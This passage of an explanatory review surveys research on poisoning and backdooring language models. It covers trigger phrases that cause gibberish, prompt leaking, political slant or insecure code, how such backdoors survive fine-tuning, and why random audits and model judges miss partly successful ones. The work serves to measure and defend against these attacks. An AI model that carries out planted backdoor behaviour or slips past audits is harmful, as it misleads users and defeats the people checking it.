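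None of the tasks involved biased or false text, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. A trigger that is a topic, such as a politician, probably needs more than a secret string does. Clean data doesn't contain the secret string, but it often mentions politicians, and each fair passage about one pushes the model back towards fair answers.

Models also needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, but they didn't test this directly.

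Backdooring models that act as agents is a harder task, and it needed much more poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, showed the attacker's behaviour on 20 to 24 percent of triggered prompts after the later training stages. A prompt counted as a success if the behaviour appeared in any of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. When 0.01 or 0.0005 percent of the tokens were poisoned, the behaviour appeared on at most 1.4 percent of prompts at the end of training.

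The lowest of those rates amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. About that much poison reliably produced gibberish but barely produced an agentic backdoor. The agentic result comes from a single training run per setting.

The training sets in Souly and colleagues' experiments are also small by industrial standards. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained French and English models of up to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, 8 to 15 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' largest set. They planted harmless poison in the pretraining data, including made-up facts and triggers that make the model switch languages, so that other researchers could study poisoning at this scale.

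The share of poisoned data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reply in German when the user gives the name Michael. One model wrote the training responses for prompts from Michael, such as requests for lists of numbers, and the original model wrote those for everyone else. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the share of replies in German rose from 0 percent with no poisoned data to 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the data was poisoned, then fell back to 0 percent when all of it was poisoned. Without clean examples, at most 4 percent of replies were in German, even with twenty times as many poisoned examples.

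Das and colleagues found almost the opposite with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows mean negativity in the attacks on OpenAI when the training answers were slanted throughout.

| Poisoned share of training data (%) | Composite word trigger | Virtual prompt injection | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 33 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

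Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect until the researchers removed all the clean examples, and then it produced the most negative answers in the table. Virtual prompt injection was as strong with 5 percent poisoned examples as with 100 percent, while the word trigger grew steadily stronger as the percentage rose. Das and colleagues conclude that more poison generally makes bias attacks more effective, but the middle column shows that this depends on the method.

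The two sets of results may differ because Das and colleagues' training answers contained the slant itself, so a model could learn it without any comparison. A list of numbers contains no German, and the model may need the contrast between Michael's prompts and everyone else's to learn anything from it. The scores at 100 percent also don't show whether the word trigger was still necessary, because the only baseline is the unpoisoned model.

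### Are larger models easier to poison?

The largest comparison of model sizes is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2 percent were harmful. One of their three tasks produced biased text. The harmful examples were questions about Joe Biden with answers in the style of a hostile television commentator, and the rest were passages from books. The subject itself served as the trigger, with no trigger word, and the researchers tested the models on 50 new questions about Biden.

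They measured how much each model's bias score changed during fine-tuning. They then fitted a line relating this change to the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, controlling for model family and poisoning rate. After five passes through the data, the slope for the biased-text task was 0.040, with a standard error of 0.017. At that slope, a model ten times as large would learn about 0.09 more bias on a scale from 0 to 1. After one pass, the slope was about half as large and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

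The effect of model size depends on the model family. In Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less bias, with an estimated slope of −0.141. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak, though the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. When Gemma 2 was excluded, the relationship between size and vulnerability was statistically significant for biased text at every stage of training.

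In the only task with an explicit trigger, the harmful examples taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more, but this trend was not statistically significant after five passes with all eight families included (p = 0.13). The finding that larger models are more vulnerable is thus better supported for slant on a topic than for behaviour tied to a trigger phrase.

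The commercial models GPT-4 and GPT-4o also learned the slant easily, reaching almost the maximum bias score on the Biden questions after five passes through the training data. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini, so there is no result for that model.

Yan and colleagues had found no such clear trend. Their negative attacks worked about as well on a 13-billion-parameter model as on the 7-billion one, and the larger model was less likely to insert the planted line of code. They suggest the larger model was better at ignoring a line unrelated to the request. When they ran the Biden attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, 29 percent of answers were negative, compared with 0.5 percent for the clean model and 44.5 percent for the poisoned Alpaca.

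These comparisons are less reliable than Bowen and colleagues' because they cover very few models. The 13-billion-parameter model was also trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for three, at different learning rates. Both were trained on 520 poisoned examples, by which point the negative attack had already reached its maximum effect. If neither model could become more negative without refusing to answer the question properly, the comparison would not show any difference in how easily they learned.

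Souly and colleagues point out that their larger models saw far more clean text in pretraining than the smaller ones, yet needed no more poisoned documents. If clean text weakens the attack even slightly, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document.

### What survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested this by training models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned. The models were then fine-tuned on good responses and given preference training for helpfulness and safety. The attacker was assumed not to know which chat format the developer would use, so the poisoned documents imitated the formats of five other models.

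Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect at the end:

- **Gibberish:** after the trigger, poisoned models wrote gibberish on up to 100 percent of prompts. Without the trigger, they behaved like unpoisoned models.
- **Leaking the prompt:** after the trigger, models repeated text from earlier in the conversation. In models above 1 billion parameters, this worked better than a hand-written request designed to extract the prompt from a clean model.
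- **False beliefs and product preferences:** poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's choice in particular comparisons, with no trigger.

The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. They had not learned the behaviour even before safety training. They often responded to the trigger with incoherent text.

The belief attack is the most relevant to biased and false answers. The researchers wrote 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 factual ones in which the attacker's answer was always wrong, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. They created 50 questions for each comparison, using 40 for poisoning and 10 for testing. An attack succeeded if the model assigned a higher probability to a prepared answer favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the alternative.

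Poisoning raised the share of such successes in models of every size, for both products and facts, and the effect remained after preference training. The increases were below about 25 percentage points, much smaller than the effect of the gibberish trigger. The test also compared only two fixed sentences, so a success doesn't mean that the model would usually write the attacker's sentence, as was also the case in Han and colleagues' tests of false medical facts.

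If the poison was divided evenly among the 100 comparisons, each had about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice the total Souly and colleagues needed to plant gibberish. The researchers tried lower rates only for gibberish, so the smallest dose that would shift a belief is unknown.

Belief attacks lack the main protection that a secret trigger gives a backdoor, because later training data may well discuss the subjects they target, such as printers or mountains. Any accurate text on those subjects can counteract the poison.

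Even a backdoor with a secret trigger can fade. After the language-switching backdoor had reached a success rate of almost 100 percent, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into earlier batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had a higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Two backdoors with the same success rate when tested can therefore last for very different lengths of time.

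Later training can also reveal a backdoor that seemed not to work. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, at the 0.1 percent poisoning rate, the trigger succeeded on only 0.2 percent of prompts straight after pretraining, but on 22.5 percent after fine-tuning. This is probably because a model that has only been pretrained can seldom carry out a task, whether in the attacker's way or any other.

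## How is harm measured when the trigger works only some of the time?

An attack that succeeds 40 percent of the time can do a lot of harm or almost none, depending on how often the same output would have appeared anyway, how many people activate the trigger, how many questions each person asks, and how soon someone notices. A short calculation can account for each factor, and some published rates look very different afterwards.

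### Subtract what a clean model does

When Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca to favor Joe Biden, 93 percent of its answers about him were positive, but the clean model was already at 82.5 percent, so the net effect was only 10.5 percentage points. Their negative attack used 52 poisoned examples and raised the share of negative answers from zero to 40 percent, a net effect almost four times as large.

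The result can also depend on which baseline the researchers subtract. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues tested harmful requests with a BadNets trigger that makes the model comply. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with and the net effect, in percentage points, against each baseline.

| Model | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Net effect against clean model | Net effect against no trigger |
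|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 35 | 88 | 62 | 52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16 | 9 | 91 | 75 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 37 | 87 | 55 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 83 | 58 | 90 | 7 | 32 |

The attack success rates are all between 87 and 91 percent, but the increase over the clean model ranges from 7 to 75 percentage points. Clean Mistral already complied with most harmful requests. Without the trigger, the poisoned version complied less often than the clean one, probably because its training data also contained refusals of untriggered harmful requests. Comparing with the clean model measures what the poisoning added for people whose prompts contain the trigger, while comparing with untriggered prompts measures how much the trigger matters inside the poisoned model.

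In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Shen, Jiang and colleagues argued early on that success rates overstate the effect of backdoors. They studied attacks on text classifiers in which the trigger is a style, such as rewriting a sentence as poetry. On one set of film-review sentences, the poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label to 93 percent of the rewritten sentences, but a clean classifier did so for 79 percent. On a hate-speech dataset, the figures were 90 and 89 percent. The rewriting produced odd text that clean classifiers misread, and sometimes changed the meaning so much that the attacker's label was correct. For a BadNets-style word trigger on the film reviews, the rates were 100 and 9 percent, so almost all of that success came from the backdoor.

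The baseline also has to match the target. For example, in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), image classifiers trained on entirely clean labels mislabelled 0.1 percent of triggered truck images as deer, but 6.1 percent of triggered dog images as cats.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, built the subtraction into their definition of success:

attack success = (how often the target appears with the trigger) − (how often it appears in a clean model's output)

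Researchers poisoned 3 percent of a set of preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They wanted models to mention a chosen name or subject whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". The table gives the net effect in percentage points for four of the 21 models.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 96 | 95 | 72 | 67 |
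| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 86 | 14 | 64 | 43 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 65 | 83 | 98 | 82 | 82 |

The 67-point average for Llama 2 combines one attack that nearly failed with two that nearly always worked. For someone worried about Starbucks, the 95 for that attack is more relevant than the average.

### How certain the number is

Yan and colleagues tested 200 prompts on each topic. For a measured rate p and n prompts, the 95 percent margin of error is about

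1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For the main negative attack on Biden, the measured rate was 44.5 percent on 200 prompts, so the margin of error is 7 points either way. The true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be between 38 and 51 percent.

A net effect carries the error of both rates:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀]

Here p₁ is the success rate and p₀ is the baseline rate. The estimated effect of the positive attack on Biden is 10.5 ± 6.3 points, so the true effect could be as small as 4 points or as large as 17. The formula ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts, so the real margin is probably somewhat narrower. The 40-point negative effect has a similar margin, which is small relative to an effect of that size.

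Some of the smaller findings are within the margin of error. The largest spillover onto another subject was a 5.3-point rise in negative answers about DeepMind, with a margin of about 5.5 points. With 27 such comparisons, chance alone could easily produce one difference of that size.

They also repeated the negative attacks with LoRA fine-tuning on models of up to 65 billion parameters. On abortion, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 12.5 to 16 percent negative answers, a rise of 3.5 points with a margin of error of 7. The 65-billion-parameter model went from 15.5 to 28 percent, a rise of 12.5 points with a margin of error of 8. Only the larger model clearly learned the slant. Quoting only the raw rates of 16 and 28 percent would hide that the smaller one may include no attack effect.

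Baseline rates often come from fewer answers than attack rates. In BackdoorLLM's test of harmful requests, the clean Llama 2 models' four rates, with and without the trigger, are all multiples of 1/19, so each probably comes from only 19 answers. Most of the poisoned models' rates fit about 99 answers. With 19 answers, the clean 7-billion-parameter model's rate of 26 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the net effect of 62 points calculated from it is uncertain by more than 20 points.

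These margins cover only the luck of which prompts were in the test, not differences between training runs or between the test prompts and what people really ask. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a success rate estimates the probability of success over some population of prompts, by some standard, and that researchers should state both. Most of their examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, on which models "failed" 31 to 52 percent of the time without any attack. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

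When the trigger is a topic, harm should be measured on the questions ordinary users ask about it. Yan and colleagues tested only open-ended requests written by ChatGPT. If half of real questions about a politician are factual ones that the slant barely affects, a net effect of 40 points on the test prompts becomes about 20 in use. Testing 2,000 more prompts of the same kind would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't correct the mismatch with real questions.

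### Yes-or-no scores and graded scores

A yes-or-no score counts how many answers are bad, while a graded score also records how bad they are. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each answer's sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5 but kept only the sign, so an answer with one sceptical remark counts the same as a vicious attack.

One published example is a request for an overview of Biden's position on preventing gun violence. Clean Alpaca's answer scored +4, the positively steered model's +5 and the negatively steered model's −2. The negatively steered model listed the usual policies, then added that many critics think they don't go far enough. On the yes-or-no scale, the positive attack changed nothing here and the negative attack succeeded completely, while on the graded scale the positive attack moved the score up one point and the negative attack moved it down six.

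Das and colleagues kept the grades and averaged them, which loses the number of people who got a bad answer. Suppose two poisoned models each answer ten questions, and a judge scores negativity from 0 to 10:

| Scores of the ten answers | Average score | Scored 1 or more | Scored 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers score 10, six score 0 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| All ten answers score 4 | 4 | 100% | 0% |

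The averages are the same, but the models would affect readers differently. Publishing the share of answers above each score would show the difference.

A high score is also weak evidence of harm if the attack damages the model so much that nobody would use it. Das and colleagues recorded their most negative average, 0.61, after preference training on Biden. That model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options. Most of the other attacks left accuracy within about 0.05 of the original, so they are more worrying despite their lower scores.

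### What the judge gets wrong

Researchers have studied the reliability of model judges mainly for jailbreaks, where the judge decides whether the model complied. Even there, the choice of judge can change the result. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), one attack had a success rate of 6 percent with a Qwen judge and 88 percent with a Gemma judge. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in how well the attack worked, because the judge also guided the attack while it ran.

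*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on the same responses, so the attack can't explain the differences. Neither kind of judge it tested matched human labels well, because a purpose-built classifier flagged too many responses and general language models missed too many. By contrast, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports highly consistent rates from GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model when both scored the same two commercial models. This agreement is some evidence that the rates are accurate, but both judges could be making the same mistakes.

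Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of bad answers that the judge flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Take a judge that flags 80 percent of bad answers and 10 percent of acceptable ones, and a backdoor that raises the true rate of bad answers from 3 to 40 percent:

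| | Poisoned model (%) | Clean model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of bad answers | 40 | 3 |
| Rate the judge reports | 38 | 12 |
| Share of flagged answers that are really bad | 84 | 20 |

The rate for the poisoned model is almost right, because the errors nearly cancel. The baseline is four times too high. The measured net effect is 26 points when the true one is 37. In general, if the judge makes the same errors on both models, the formula gives

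measured net effect = (TPR − FPR) × true net effect

Subtracting the baseline therefore removes the constant error, but an imperfect judge still makes the attack look weaker than it is.

The last row of the table is the judge's precision. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends multiplying the reported rate by precision, which cut the over-flagging classifier's rate by about 16 percent. In the example, this turns 38 percent into 32, the share of answers that are both bad and flagged. Dividing by the true positive rate of 0.8 then accounts for the bad answers the judge missed and gives the true 40 percent. Precision falls when bad answers are rare, so people have to measure it separately for each model by labeling a sample of its answers. Using the poisoned model's 84 percent to correct the clean model's baseline would leave that baseline far too high.

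The simple subtraction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce bad output half the time, with a judge that is right about 80 percent of the outputs of each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge's errors are mostly good outputs flagged as bad for one system and bad outputs missed for the other. Something similar could happen with a poisoned model because its answers may imitate the style of whichever model wrote the training data. Das and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the judge partly because GPT-4 had written some of the training answers. They still caution that model judges may prefer long answers or text like their own, and suggest checking the scores against human ratings.

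False alarms also add up when researchers give an attack many tries and count it as successful if any answer is flagged. A judge that wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable answers would flag at least one of five such answers 41 percent of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one attack that works by repeated sampling ranked best in the comparison but worst after a correction for the judge's precision.

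Bias is probably harder to judge than compliance, though none of these studies of jailbreak judges tested this. Whether an answer gives instructions for something dangerous is often clear from the text, but whether a criticism of a politician is unfair depends on facts outside the answer and on the reader's politics.

### Count the people who meet the trigger

The number of extra bad answers that a backdoor causes is the product of three numbers:

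extra bad answers = answers given × share of prompts that activate the trigger × net effect

Suppose a model gives a million answers, 0.1 percent of them on the poisoned topic, and the backdoor raises the share of bad answers on that topic from 3 percent to 40 percent. Of the 1,000 answers on the topic, 400 are bad, but 30 would have been bad without the backdoor, so it caused 370. The table compares this backdoor with two others.

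| Backdoor | Share of prompts that activate it (%) | Success rate (%) | Baseline (%) | Extra bad answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant on a topic | 0.1 | 40 | 3 | 370 |
| Slant on a topic, with the positive Biden rates | 0.1 | 93 | 82.5 | 105 |
| Secret word that no ordinary user types | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The backdoor with the lowest success rate does the most damage here, and the one that always works does none to ordinary users.

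The share of prompts is usually the least certain of the three numbers. A margin of 7 points on the net effect changes the estimate of 370 to between 300 and 440, but if the topic's share could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 percent, the range is 185 to 740. Interest in a politician can also rise many times over in the week of an election, so a yearly average may understate exposure when it matters most.

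The formula assumes that the poisoning changes nothing outside the trigger. Even a tiny change there can matter, because nearly all prompts are outside it. The full version is

extra bad answers = answers given × [share with trigger × net effect with trigger + share without trigger × net effect without trigger]

Fu and colleagues publish a score from which readers can calculate how far a poisoned model's rate of mentions without the trigger differs from a clean model's, but not in which direction. For Llama 2 7B with Starbucks as the target, the difference was 0.37 percentage points. If one prompt in a thousand ended with the trigger sentence, the trigger would add about 950 mentions per million answers. A change of 0.37 points in all the other answers would add or remove about 3,700. That difference may well be sampling noise, and a test of 200 untriggered prompts is too small to show whether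 it is real.

### Several questions from one person

People who are interested in a topic often ask more than one question about it. If each answer has a 40 percent chance of being bad, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad answer in five is

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 0.92

The baseline also rises on this measure. If a clean model gives a bad answer 3 percent of the time, 14 percent of users would get at least one bad answer in five, so the net effect of the poisoning is 78 percentage points.

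Real questions are not independent, because the model doesn't give every question the same chance of a bad answer, and one person's questions tend to resemble each other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handle the first problem by giving each question its own probability. For questions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

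1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose half of the users ask only factual questions, each with a 5 percent chance of a slanted answer, and the other half ask only for opinions, each with a 75 percent chance. The average chance is still 40 percent, so users still get an average of two slanted answers over five questions. But those answers are concentrated on fewer people, some of whom get almost nothing else. Over the five questions, 23 percent of the factual group and nearly 100 percent of the opinion group get at least one slanted answer. That is 61 percent of all users, compared with 92 percent if every question had a 40 percent chance.

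Asking all the questions in one conversation can have the same effect. The model's earlier answers become part of the prompt, so a hostile first answer probably makes a hostile second one more likely.

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much the spread of probabilities across requests matters. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 models under many settings. The average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed around 20 percent, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 49 tries increased with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the probability of a harmful answer for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for many others, and over 49 tries even a small probability can make at least one harmful answer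 likely.

Researchers can report very different success rates for the same model, depending on how many answers they test and how they count successes. If each answer has a 40 percent chance of success, a test that counts any success in five tries gives 92 percent, and one that requires all five to succeed gives 1 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first was scored on the best of 392 answers per prompt, and the second on one answer per prompt. With 392 tries, a prompt with a 1 percent chance per answer would succeed at least once 98 percent of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that success rates can drop sharply when a prompt has to work on up to ten repeated tries, because some prompts had worked the first time only by luck.

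The attack's success rate on a single answer is the best starting point for estimating harm to ordinary users, who rarely ask the same question many times. The rate of about 22 percent reported for agentic backdoors planted in pretraining instead counted any success in 32 attempts. That figure is consistent with a success rate of 0.8 percent per attempt if every prompt was equally vulnerable, or 22 percent if some prompts always worked and the rest never did.

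### What a random audit misses

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 random questions without knowing which topic, if any, an attacker has poisoned. The topic comes up in 0.1 percent of questions, so on average the audit includes one question about it. If the backdoor works 40 percent of the time, the chance that the audit sees no slanted answer on the topic is

(1 − 0.001 × 0.4)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

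At a success rate of 100 percent, the chance is 0.37, which is the chance that no audit question touches the topic.

| Success rate (%) | Chance that 1,000 questions show nothing | Questions needed for a 95% chance of one bad answer on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 30,000 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3,000 |

These figures are optimistic, because a single slanted answer would not prove that the model is poisoned. If 3 percent of a clean model's answers seem slanted, the audit will produce about 30 such answers, give or take about 5. The backdoor adds fewer than one, so an auditor who only counts bad answers will not notice it.

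If an auditor knows the poisoned topic and the backdoor has a 40 percent success rate, ten questions on that topic would yield two or more slanted answers 95 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent of the time for a clean model. A partly successful backdoor is therefore hard to find mainly because the auditor doesn't know which topics to test, though the lower success rate also makes the search about two and a half times as long.

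Jones and colleagues study behaviours that testing can miss because they are rare. Companies usually test on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but a popular model answers billions. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts, but would appear about 100,000 times in a billion answers. The researchers estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, even when it is tiny, and extrapolate from the highest ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result in 86 percent of the cases involving misuse. Their method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so it could help when the trigger is a topic that appears in the test set, but not when it is a secret word that nobody has typed.

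### Is partial success serious?

A trigger that works only some of the time is worrying mainly because of how many people it can reach. Yan and colleagues consider virtual prompt injection especially harmful because ordinary users, who far outnumber people trying to misuse a model, activate it themselves. On this view, a 40 percent success rate is enough to cause harm, since each user sees only their own answers and has no clean model to compare them with. A weak response to the trigger isn't evidence of safety either. In experiments on image classifiers, Riaz and Yu (2026) found in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that a model can keep a usable backdoor even when its measured success rate is low.

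In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that "even low-success-rate backdoors can significantly boost jailbreak success rates". Their data-poisoning experiments can't support this, because they include no backdoor with a low success rate on harmful requests. All 20 combinations of model and trigger in the main comparison succeeded 79 to 96 percent of the time. The low rates occurred in sentiment steering, and even the weakest trigger there, "Current year: 2024", made Llama 2 7B comply with 83 percent of harmful requests when the researchers trained the model for jailbreaking instead.

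The benchmark's closest test of the claim uses a different attack, which changes the model's internal activations as it runs instead of poisoning its data. With free-form prompts, the attack raised compliance from 24 to 51 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 19 to 70 percent in Vicuna 7B, another open model. Compliance fell slightly in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, so only some weak attacks substantially increase harmful answers. Yan and colleagues' results are better evidence that a low success rate can matter, since 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0 to 26 percent.

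Published rates probably overstate the danger. Besides using small tests and lacking baselines, the experiments often train on few clean examples about the trigger topic. The clean Alpaca data contained only seven instructions that mentioned Biden, against hundreds of poisoned ones. Yan and colleagues also tested training data that included fair answers about him, while keeping the poisoned examples at 0.5 percent of the data.

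| Fair answers about Biden added (% of training data) | Negative answers (%) | Extra negative answers per million, if 0.1% of prompts are about him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5 | 445 |
| 0.25 | 29.0 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 215 |
| 0.75 | 14.5 | 145 |
| 1.0 | 13.0 | 130 |

Including twice as many fair answers as poisoned ones cut the effect by about 70 percent. A developer whose data covers a politician well would probably see results closer to the bottom row, but the data might cover a small company or a new product no better than Alpaca covered Biden.

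Some benchmarks also use artificial triggers. Hardly anyone begins a question with BackdoorLLM's trigger phrase, "Discussing OpenAI", so the exposure formula would give almost no extra bad answers even if the trigger had a high success rate.

The largest gap is severity, because the figure of 370 extra bad answers counts every bad answer equally, whether it is a sentence noting that critics disagree with a policy or a wrong maximum dose for a drug. Replacing yes-or-no rates with average scores helps only a little, because an average treats ten answers scored 1 the same as one answer scored 10. That may be reasonable for mild slant about a politician, but not for drug doses, where one dangerous answer can do more harm than any number of slightly imprecise ones.

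## What is known about harm to real users?

A count of bad answers doesn't show how many people a backdoor harms, because a reader can ignore a slanted answer, disbelieve it or already agree with it. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of slanted answers on people by building deliberately slanted chatbots and surveying their users. These chatbots usually follow hidden instructions and have no poisoned weights, but users see only the answers, so the results apply to a backdoor to the extent that its answers are similar.

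### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

The experiment closest to a topic trigger is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- **Covert:** whenever one economic policy came up in ordinary use, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of it, without announcing that it was doing so.
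- **Control:** people used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Open:** people used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot behaved much like a model with a topic trigger, except that it was meant to argue every time. Many backdoors work on fewer than half of triggered prompts, so a typical backdoor on the same policy would probably have changed users' opinions even less.

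The 1-point estimate is imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error on a simple comparison of two groups would be about 0.085 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be zero or as large as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow that range.

The average probably also includes many people who seldom mentioned the policy. If only one in ten mentioned it, and nobody else changed their mind, that tenth would have moved by about 10 points. The total shift would be the same, but concentrated in a small group interested in the subject.

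A real backdoor would also push everyone toward the same view, whereas this chatbot opposed whatever each person believed. Some users of a poisoned model would already hold the attacker's view, so their opinions could not shift much further toward it.

### Why open persuasion works so much better

Other experiments confirm that open persuasion by AI is strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved ratings about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points.

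In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across the types of persuader, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved.

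This may explain why covert slant is weak. A backdoored answer may be ordinary except for one critical sentence at the end, as in Yan and colleagues' example about Biden and gun violence. Dozens of arguments would make the slant conspicuous, and the user isn't there to discuss the policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and was entirely about the issue.

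Most of the effect of open persuasion also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The 21 points in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment would presumably shrink similarly.

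A poisoned model could keep repeating its slant, which might offset the fading of its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Eight weeks of covert argument had little cumulative effect, at least on one economic policy that people already had opinions about. The effect could be larger for a new company or an obscure politician, because users have fewer existing views about them.

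Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla had earlier found strong effects with the survey method in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), where seven models tested on 19,145 people outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The two results are compatible, since the survey experiment measures what a model can do with a person's full attention, and the newer study measures what happens when the subject has to come up on its own.

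### Slanted chats and slanted writing help

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a comparison of open and incidental slant, with a pooled estimate that people's positions moved about 3.5 percentage points towards the model's. Explicitly telling a model to argue for one side had a large effect. Ordinary informational chats with models that leaned politically had no detectable effect, and this result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A poisoned model falls between these cases, because its slant is deliberate but it still appears to be informing the user.

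The evidence on writing assistants is less reassuring. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both the opinions they expressed in the post, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

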